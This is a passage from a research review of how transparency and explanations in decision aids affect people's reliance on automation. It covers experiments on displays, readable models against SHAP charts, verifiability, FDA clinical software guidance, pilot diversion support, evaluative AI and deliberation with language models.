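The pattern makes sense, because process information is most useful to someone who can use it to make a decision, and people who only watch a self-driving car or a robot have no decision to make. But this kind of review counts how many studies found an effect, which gives little information about the effect's size. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, some papers reported hardly any statistics, and only five measured situation awareness, workload and performance together.

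Two later meta-analyses, which pool effect sizes across studies, seem to contradict each other. Sargent and colleagues, as summarised by Pharmer and colleagues, found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

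The two conflict less than they seem to. Failing to establish an average benefit doesn't show that there is none, and with only ten studies of varied tasks and displays, either remains quite possible. Sargent and colleagues also defined transparency broadly, including displays of raw data, ratings of the machine's confidence and instructions about its algorithms. Only some of that is process information in the sense that matters here.

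They also found that transparency made people depend on automation significantly more, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from people accepting advice more readily, not from being better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. An average across studies cannot separate the two. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which transparency made people so inclined to agree with the automation that they used it less accurately.

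### Letting operators choose the detail

If too little information hides errors and too much gets in the way, an obvious compromise is to let operators open the details when they want them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies, using the same kind of vehicle-choosing task as the 2024 experiment in which the fuller display raised sensitivity. Each participant worked with a sparse display, a full display and one that let them choose when to see the details.

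Given the choice, participants opened the fuller version on 41% of missions. They opened it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but the seriousness of a possible mistake did not affect how often they opened it. Their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display.

Some arithmetic suggests why letting operators choose when to see the details was unlikely to improve accuracy. Suppose operators catch 50% of the aid's errors with the sparse display and 75% with the full one. If they open the details on 41% of missions without knowing where the errors are, they will catch about 60%. If they open them on exactly the missions where the aid is wrong, they will catch 75%, the same as with a permanent full display. Choice can do better than a permanent full display only if the details do harm on some missions, for example by confusing people or wasting their time. Operators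 also have to sense which missions need checking, and the most dangerous errors may be in advice that looks routine.

The studies were not an entirely fair test of the idea, because the fixed full display did not improve accuracy this time either, so the people who could choose had no accuracy gain to match. The fixed display did speed up decisions. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all their work with this task, higher fixed transparency improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and raised trust. On this evidence, a designer who has to pick one option should probably leave the useful details on the screen.

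Prompting people to be careful has not worked much better. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, which used a similar task, participants whose trust did not match the aid's reliability got a message telling them to take their time and check the display. The fuller display improved accuracy with or without the message, but the message itself did not improve accuracy.

### Students and professionals

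Most of these results come from novices doing simplified tasks. *Novices as models of expert operators* summarises experiments for the US nuclear regulator in which students doing simplified control-room tasks faced mental demands comparable to those on experienced operators doing fuller versions. Findings about workload may therefore transfer reasonably well to experienced operators.

Assuming the same about catching errors is riskier. A student checking an aid's choice of vehicle applies a short list of rules to information on the screen. A turbine operator who suspects a reading draws on years of experience of how the plant behaves. That experience could make the operator quicker to use a display of the process, or it could make the display unnecessary. Professionals also have other work to do. Reading a display for five seconds only delays a student, but an operator may miss something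 elsewhere in that time, as seems to have happened with the start-up agent.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that studies with experts in realistic settings have generally found transparency beneficial. But these studies have seldom tested the same thing as the student experiments. The pilots in the second NASA experiment never received wrong advice. Drivers in the self-driving car studies watched and could not take over. The nuclear crews had real disturbances to find, but they were supervising automation, not judging its recommendations. So the evidence that process displays help people reject bad advice comes mainly from novices. The studies of professionals mainly show how transparency affects noticing trouble and responding to it.

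For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships clear of collisions and groundings. Transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the situation when the display included the system's reasoning. This delay hardly matters on an open sea when the other ship is several miles off, but in a crowded strait it might use up the time needed to turn. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* advises care with such displays wherever decisions are urgent.

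## Advice from learned models whose steps cannot be read, 2016 to 2026

MYCIN could display its rules because people had written them. With machine learning, a computer works out its own settings from thousands of past cases, so there is no list of rules to show. Developers can record every calculation such a model makes, but the record may be useless to the person who has to act on the result. A small neural network with 200 inputs and two layers of 100 units does about 30,000 multiplications for each patient, and a physician would not recognise any of them as a step in reasoning.

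Some designers therefore use only models that are simple enough to read. Others keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation.

### A score and a chart

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within a month, so that a nurse can visit them at home. A readable model for this might be a points score, with the points worked out from old records:

score = 1 × (over 75) + 3 × (heart failure) + 2 × (hospital stays in the past year) − 2 × (someone at home to help)

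The hospital arranges a visit for anyone who scores 5 or more. An 80-year-old with heart failure, one earlier stay and a daughter at home scores 1 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 4, so gets no visit. A nurse who knows that the daughter has moved away can remove the −2, get 6 and arrange the visit.

Now suppose the hospital uses a neural network, which puts another patient's risk at 40%. A feature-importance chart beside that number uses bars to show how much each fact about the patient contributed. The chart starts from 10% and adds 15 points for heart failure and 15 for poor kidney function.

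The bars come from separate software that runs the network on altered versions of the patient's record and summarises how the output changes. Suppose the network gives 40% to patients with both conditions and 10% to everyone else. SHAP, a common method for making such charts, in effect adds the conditions in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Heart failure adds nothing if it comes first and 30 points if it comes second, so its bar is 15 points long, as is the kidney bar. If the nurse then finds that the kidney result belongs to a different patient, subtracting its bar from 40% gives a risk of 25%, but the network gives 10% when run again on the corrected record.

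Only the points score shows the process behind its result. Its four terms are the whole calculation, so a reader can work out exactly how correcting one of them would change the score. The bars in the chart are accurate as averages, but they do not show the steps the network took. The chart was still of some use, because the nurse learned from it that the network had used a kidney result.

Like MYCIN's rules, the score leaves out the reasons behind it. Patients with someone at home get −2 because that number fitted the old records, in which they came back less often. Perhaps relatives notice problems early, or perhaps people who live with family are healthier to begin with. A nurse can't tell from the score whether a helpful neighbour should count.

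### Readable models and unusual apartments

Researchers have found simple, readable models that predict as accurately as complex ones, and in those cases there seems little reason to accept a model nobody can follow. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021) that reading the model did not help people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which works like the points score.

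The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predictions. Only some of them saw the formula behind the predictions. The formula used either two of the facts, bathrooms and floor area, or all eight. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

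Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. But on the ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than other people did, although it was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't. They could have seen the cause in the linear formula, which adds the same amount for each extra bathroom, however few bedrooms there are.

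Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload may have kept people who were busy with the formula from noticing the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants got a note pointing out that these apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. The disadvantage had also shrunk in the third experiment, where people made their own estimate before they saw the model's.

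The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and an estate agent would probably notice a third bathroom without help. Still, the formula may have divided the participants' attention, just as the start-up agent's extra screens seem to have divided the nuclear crews' attention.

Exact figures can also confuse people. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026), seven people tried a chatbot that recommends laptops. A fixed formula ranked the laptops by penalizing each one for missing the user's requirements, and users could open a table of the exact penalties. The table caused the most severe usability problem in the study. One participant asked why the price penalty was 34%, and was puzzled that a laptop had lost points over storage, which the participant had never mentioned.

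As a process display should, the table showed that the chatbot had assumed a storage requirement, which the participant could have corrected. But the participant saw it as one more confusing number. A line such as "we assumed you need 512 GB" would have disclosed less of the formula and been easier to act on.

### Explanations that win agreement

Post hoc explanations are more worrying because they can persuade people without informing them. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) point out that this was also true when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

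In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI help did better than people without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to that result. The average covers many kinds of task and explanation, so some explanations may still help.

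More recent experiments take into account whether the advice was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an aid that draws on more than one kind of data. Participants got either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each kind of data, with or without an explanation in words. The study measured "appropriate reliance", which counts accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined recommendation and by 3.8 with the separate ones.

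The modest overall gain with explanations did not appear when the advice was wrong. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.515). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* therefore warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Splitting up the recommendation to show intermediate results measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice.

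A score for appropriate reliance can rise simply because people accept more recommendations. Suppose 80 of an aid's 100 recommendations are right, and an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to accept each one. They then accept four more right recommendations and one more wrong one, so the score rises by three points even though they are no better at spotting errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, favours a stricter definition that requires sensitivity, which a single combined percentage cannot establish.

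*How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025), a doctoral research proposal, reports an earlier finding by the same research group that misleading explanations led to worse decisions even when the AI's advice was correct. The proposal gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The finding is plausible, because a person who notices a silly reason may well reject a sound recommendation along with it.

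Giving people the evidence instead of an account of the reasoning may be one way round the problem. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on fact-checking with AI, distinguishes methods that get people to weigh the evidence for themselves from methods that help them understand the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more often (r = 0.26), while those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less. These are correlations, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

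The most encouraging result comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a study of a chatbot that analyses sequences of recorded events. Each claim the chatbot makes about the data has a link that opens a small window with the steps of the analysis and their results. In one online experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these links than with no explanation. In another, participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the links than with either no explanation or the program code.

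Together, those results are consistent with a gain in sensitivity. Code is a more complete record than the window, but people have to work out what it does, whereas the window gave them the results of each step. The experiments measured ratings, not decisions, and the two halves of the pattern come from different experiments, so the natural next test would be a trial in which people act on the claims.

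### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. They use this to explain why some explanations help and most do not. On this view, whether the explanation matches how the AI reached the answer matters little for a single decision.

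Their main example is a maze in which the AI has to say whether there is a way from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", a person can either trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws a path, the person can trace it, and the answer is right if the path never crosses a wall. This check works whether the AI found the path by searching, by guessing or by some process that nobody understands.

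Some arithmetic shows how much this can save. Suppose it takes 60 seconds to solve a maze and 10 seconds to trace a path, and that for mazes with a way through, the AI draws a valid path 80% of the time. Someone who traces every path and solves the maze only when the path fails needs 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds on average. In general, checking saves time if

time to check < share of valid answers × time to solve

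Accuracy benefits too. If people can always recognise a right answer and otherwise solve the problem themselves, then

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70% of the time, this gives 94%, the same as the perfect filter in the worked example at the start. Even a poor adviser can be useful on these terms. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time working with a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they are right 82% of the time.

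Medical images are harder. If an AI reads a chest CT scan for cancer and highlights the area that most influenced its answer, the contents of that area determine what a radiologist can check.

| Answer and display | What the person can check | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: "yes", with a valid path | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Maze: "yes", but the path crosses a wall | That the path is wrong | Solve the maze, since another path may exist |
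| Maze: "no" | Nothing, as there is no path to draw | Solve the maze |
| Scan: "cancer", highlight outside the lung | That the reason is bad | Diagnose from scratch, since the answer may still be right |
| Scan: "cancer", highlight on a nodule | That there is a nodule | Judge whether it is malignant |
| Scan: "no cancer" | Very little | Read the whole scan |

Supporters of explanations often cite the case where the highlight falls outside the lung, and explanations do help there. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI can make a bad decision for a credible reason. If the AI mistakes a harmless nodule for cancer, it will highlight a sensible place, and the highlight may make the wrong diagnosis more convincing to the radiologist. A highlight can help the radiologist check whether there is a nodule at all, since looking at one spot is quicker than searching the lung. It helps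 much less in checking whether the nodule is cancer, which may take a biopsy to settle.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In 24 of the results, the explanation did not allow verification. The pair failed to beat both in 21 of these, and in the other three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. Most of the 24 used feature importance, for tasks such as predicting reoffending or choosing a treatment for sepsis. In the other five, the maze and four kinds of question answering, the explanation allowed verification and the pair beat both.

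There is some reason to doubt so clean a split. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already public, and five successes are not many. Beating both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a physician 70%, an explanation could help the physician catch several serious errors without lifting the pair above 95%. The theory would be more convincing if it predicted new results. Fok and Weld offer a prediction about a maze with three exits, where the user must decide which exit is nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit won't help, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three will. Even then, the user would have to trust that each path was the shortest.

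They also distinguish too sharply between showing the process and supporting verification. In the diversion case, the program's record could not prove that Pueblo was the best airport, but it let the captain check one of the inputs, the old wind report. Process displays can help with verification whenever they show a step that the operator can check independently. A bar that gives heart failure 15 points cannot be checked this way, because a patient's chart has no correct point value to compare it with.

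Some predictions can't be checked at the time because the outcome isn't settled yet. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications that get the same advice from the AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, accepting the advice was right once and wrong once, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge whether people follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than the person is. This standard is fairer to the decision-maker, but it requires people to know how good they and the AI are at similar cases, which they often don't. The unpredictability of people's lives may also partly explain a low d′ in experiments on risk scores.

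### Analysts and restaurant managers

Some of the better results come from professionals who could compare the machine's output with what they already knew. In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) gave ten intelligence analysts from British police, military and prison services an exercise based on a real investigation. The analysts had to work out who owned the phone that had sent a known criminal the text message "I'll buy the gun". They put questions to Pan, a program that turns ordinary language into database searches and shows the results as a network of people, phones and companies.

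All ten saw the network, and five could also read the purpose and limits of each search. One very important limit was that when an analyst asked how two people were connected, Pan searched for the shortest chain between them and stopped after three links.

One analyst with the descriptions at first assumed that if Pan found no path, none existed. Ten seconds later, after reading the description, the analyst said "but it is only looking for three. Oh right" and went on to plan further questions. Every analyst without the descriptions misunderstood some of the searches. One dismissed a person in the network as a "red herring" after overlooking connections the search had not returned.

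The analysts with the descriptions made fewer mistaken remarks about the system (p = 0.005), had fewer pauses of over three minutes (p = 0.009) and finished sooner. They were no better at reading the network itself, which suggests that the descriptions, not general ability, made the difference. But each group had only five people. Hepenstal and colleagues were also testing their own program, and a researcher operated it for the analysts, knowing which version each one had. All ten analysts reached a plausible conclusion, and the evidence in the exercise could not confirm any single suspect, so the study can't show that the descriptions prevented wrong conclusions.

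Pan was also easier to explain than a neural network because its searches followed fixed procedures that someone could describe in a sentence. Analysts learned from these descriptions what an empty result meant, and they could test that understanding with their next question.

Restaurant managers have used a more opaque system, software that predicts a restaurant's revenue for each hour of the coming week. It uses whichever of three learned models, one of them a neural network, has worked best at that restaurant. Managers can change the forecast before they plan staff shifts. Researchers followed two restaurants of the same chain, less than a kilometre apart, for three weeks with the ordinary software and three weeks with an added display. The display showed one manager the weather forecasts, past revenue and holidays that the software had used, and showed the other a list of local events,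 which the software had not used.

| | Inputs the software used | Events the software left out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the manager changed | Up from 35% to 63% | Down from 53% to 51% |
| Effect of the changes on error, before | 4.2% more error | 0.7% more error |
| Effect of the changes on error, after | 4.4% less error | 1.7% less error |
| Trust | Higher, mainly in the software's competence | Lower, mainly in its reliability |

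Both managers made the forecasts worse before they had the displays and improved them afterwards. The manager who saw the inputs intervened far more often, despite trusting the software more. The other manager, who saw the missing events, used the software better but trusted it less. Judging the displays by trust ratings would therefore have meant dropping the second one, even though it helped.

Neither display showed how the models combined their data. A manager who knew the forecast's inputs could see whether it already allowed for a holiday, and a manager who knew that it ignored concerts could adjust for one. The improvement may partly reflect easier weeks or practice, since each display had only one manager and the before and after periods covered different weeks. But it fits the idea that inputs are often the most useful part of a process to disclose, especially when the calculation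 is unreadable.

### The US test for clinical software

In the United States, the regulation of clinical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical software from the definition of a medical device, and so from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight of devices. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision and not replace it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

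The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January with a minor correction to a version from earlier that month. In August the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, but its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no change of policy.

For the condition about independent review, the January guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers disclose:

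- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

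The guidance also advises putting the most important information first to avoid overload. It is not binding, so developers may satisfy the law in another way.

Software for urgent decisions fails the condition about independent review however much it discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit there from the condition about supporting decisions, and still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. Software that reads CT scans remains a device because it analyses images, so no highlight or explanation can exempt it.

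The guidance includes two examples that fail only because they disclose too little. One program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It doesn't make clear which information it takes from the patient's record, how varied the training cases were or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

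Judging by the experiments, some of these disclosures are more valuable than others. A physician can read the matching studies and judge whether the patients in them resemble this one, and can fill in a missing test result. A list of the most influential variables is closer to a feature-importance chart, which may do more to persuade people to agree than to expose a mistake. The guidance says that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but the disclosures it recommends do not include evidence that clinicians who see this information reject more of the wrong recommendations.

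## Advice that follows the user's own decision steps, 2021 to 2026

The FDA's condition about independent review assumes that the software produces a recommendation and a clinician then checks it. Some researchers argue instead that the person's own decision process most needs support, and that the machine's recommendation should come late or not at all.

They argue that a physician who begins with the symptoms and works towards a diagnosis is reasoning forwards, while one who begins with the program's diagnosis and looks for findings that fit it is reasoning backwards and may stop looking once a few do. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, adds that a recommendation requires the physician to work out what caused the program's output as well as what caused the symptoms. An explanation of the model may take attention away from the patient.

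Many airlines train pilots to make decisions in the fixed steps of FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. An automated recommendation comes at the decision step, so a pilot who wants to check it has to go back through the facts, options and risks with an answer already in mind.

The simplest remedy is to delay the recommendation. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues made people commit to an answer, wait, or ask for the advice before they saw it. According to Miller, these designs slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve decisions, and participants liked them least. Participants also got no help while they were thinking.

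What Zhang and colleagues call process-oriented support helps users with the earlier steps of a decision. They cite a tool that guides pathologists to parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without showing how the model classified those parts. Its designers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged areas can be fairly sure the rest is clear.

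### Thirty-two pilots and four versions

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on diversions. Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines each flew three flights alone in an Airbus A320 simulator. A tablet showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Eight pilots used each version:

- The baseline showed only the table, and only once an emergency had begun.
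- The recommendation version put up to three recommended airports at the top of the table and marked unmet criteria in yellow or red.
- The continuous version recommended nothing, but pilots could use the table and its coloured warnings during normal flight. In an emergency, the warnings adjusted to the type of problem.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

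The most revealing flight was to Hamburg, where a power cut closed the airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no data showing that Hanover was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. As with the missing hospitals in the Pueblo example, pilots had to think of something that was not on the screen.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved against the baseline after an engine failure |
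|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendation group did significantly worse than the baseline group (p = 0.02). The two pilots in that group who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options. With eight pilots per version, though, the differences between the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. Pilots did no better with any of them than with the plain table.

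The continuous version may also have misled pilots, by marking Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots knew the wetness was harmless, but several found the colour hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," and looked at Hanover instead.

On another flight, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.073). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it first. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) suggests that a recommendation is quicker to use when it fits reasoning the pilot has already done.

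Preparation helped less when events differed from what the pilots had prepared for. The engine failure kept them busy for several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier assessment was out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination. Decision times on that flight did not differ between versions.

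### A different job for transparency

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having the information in one place, which even the baseline offered. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot compared the problem with recommendations to crew practice, where the captain should let the first officer speak first, because a first officer who has heard the captain's favourite airport will probably agree.

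Few pilots wanted to know how the algorithm worked. Three asked why it had recommended an airport and four asked how it weighted the criteria. But seventeen asked exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transparency serves a different purpose in process-oriented support.

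| | Recommendation-centred support | Process-oriented support |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Solve the task for the user | Help with the hard parts of the user's task |
| User starts from | The system's answer | The situation |
| Recommendation | The main output | Optional, and late |
| Transparency helps the user judge | Whether the advice is correct | Whether the information fits what the user is trying to do |
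| User's control | Mostly to accept or reject | To change criteria and use some parts but not others |

Control over the criteria also let some pilots edit them until the software recommended the airport they already preferred. They then took the recommendation as confirmation, but it was poor evidence because they had produced it themselves. Editing was more useful to a pilot who could not get the software to recommend the preferred airport and reconsidered.

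### Context before advice

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) looked at whether people judge advice better after studying the situation. Online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to send a probe down along a path a computer had proposed. A third of the experimental groups went straight to six charts of the path. The others first saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle, and some had to answer questions about them. Everyone made an initial decision, saw whether the computer recommended landing, and then made a final decision.

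The computer was always right for the first 90 participants, so agreeing with it meant being correct. Participants' initial decisions matched the computer's 60 to 85% of the time without the context and 80 to 95% with it. Final agreement was around 90% in all groups, because people without the context changed their minds to match the computer.

For another 90 participants, the computer was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. Context did not significantly change how often their initial decisions matched the computer's. People with the context followed the computer's wrong recommendations significantly less often in their final decisions (p = 0.0006), though still around 40% of the time. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

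Srivastava and colleagues describe their technique as changing the order in which people see context and advice, but their experiment also changed what people saw. The comparison groups never saw the context, even after the recommendation, so they could not learn in which weather the computer failed. The other groups also saw the computer's assessment of the conditions before they judged the path, and that assessment was always right. The results support giving people the context, but they don't show whether it has to come first. Testing that would require showing everyone the same information and varying only when the advice appears.

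### Evidence for and against

Miller would usually leave the recommendation out. He imagines two friends named Bluster and Prudence. Bluster announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Of more than 100 people at one of his talks, only three preferred Bluster. Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI. It resembles the critiquing programs of the 1990s and the advice Woods asked for in 1985, but the user can ask about any option, including ones they don't favour.

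His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diseases to three, without ranking them. A physician who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change count against it. The physician can then check the evidence for and against melanoma in the same way.

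The evidence against the user's hypothesis is the important part. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one explanation did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence that it was wrong.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculated such evidence with a measure called weight of evidence:

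weight of evidence = log (how common the finding is if the hypothesis is true ÷ how common it is if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose 30% of cheap houses are very old, compared with 10% of other houses. The ratio is 3, so its logarithm is positive, and being very old is evidence that a house is cheap. If a third of all houses are cheap, learning that a house is very old raises the odds that it is cheap from 1:2 to 3:2, a probability of 60%.

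In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The last two rows give d′ and c, calculated from the group averages.

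| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| c | −0.78 | −0.16 | −0.39 |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the evidence on every price also helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones, and took no longer. But they still agreed with about half of the model's errors. Evidence from a mistaken model can mislead people as much as its recommendation can. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured "medium", and everyone who saw it in a smaller follow-up study chose that price.

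Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median. He graded the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The evaluative AI group, who could open the evidence for and against, scored worst at 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for those with only a recommendation. The differences between the groups were not significant. The evaluative AI group also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people with no help.

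Only 63% of these participants opened the evidence every time, and they usually clicked on both sides within seconds. A similar share, about two-thirds, opened every document offered in *Show me the evidence*, where participants judged the AI's output well whichever explanation they had. Those documents gave participants facts they could use to check a claim, whereas Kornowicz's bars only showed how the model had weighted facts already on the screen, such as a person's age and education.

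Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between people who got no help, people who got recommendations and people who explored the evidence without recommendations. Recommendations lowered the threshold for reporting a theme, while evidence alone left it about the same as no help. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. But their participants were very reluctant to report a theme to begin with (criterion c of about 1.16), so a lower threshold brought them closer to neutral. The lower threshold could still do harm where false alarms have serious consequences, as in their example of a forensic analyst accusing a suspect.

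Miller took part in two of these three tests, and only one of them found better decisions. The approach has still been put into practice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which gives power-grid control room operators the evidence for and against a range of actions.

### Discussing the decision with a language model

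Unlike a list of evidence, a language model can respond to the user's reasons. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built an assistant for predicting whether a graduate school will admit an applicant. The user first rates how much each aspect of the application, such as research ability, helps or hurts. The assistant compares these ratings with those of a separate prediction model, then discusses the differences with the user, and either can revise their assessment. On cases that both people and the model found hard, with accuracy around 50 to 55%, this led to better decisions and more appropriate reliance than advice with an ordinary explanation.

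The assistant's compromises are a risk as well as a benefit. If the assistant accepts a mistaken view because the user argues well for it, the user loses an independent check.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared a version of a language model that made suggestions with one that commented on the user's own reasoning and extended it. The commenting version generally made people more reflective and helped them reach better outcomes. The suggestions took less effort to use and gave people new directions to consider.

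*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) lets users correct the model's work before it reaches an answer. The tool splits a decision based on a long report into steps such as the goal, the assumptions and a comparison of options. Users can edit each step before the tool generates the next. It links claims to passages that support or contradict them, and switches off poorly supported assumptions, which the user can restore. Thirteen people used both this tool and ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who did not know which tool a person had used preferred the justifications written with *Criticality*. The raters judged how well people argued, so their preference does not show that the tool led to better decisions.

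A language model can also write a persuasive case for one answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve accuracy. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped greatly on questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw the model's answers and explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. The explanations may have helped because readers can check each step of an argument about a logic puzzle against the question. Even so, people corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

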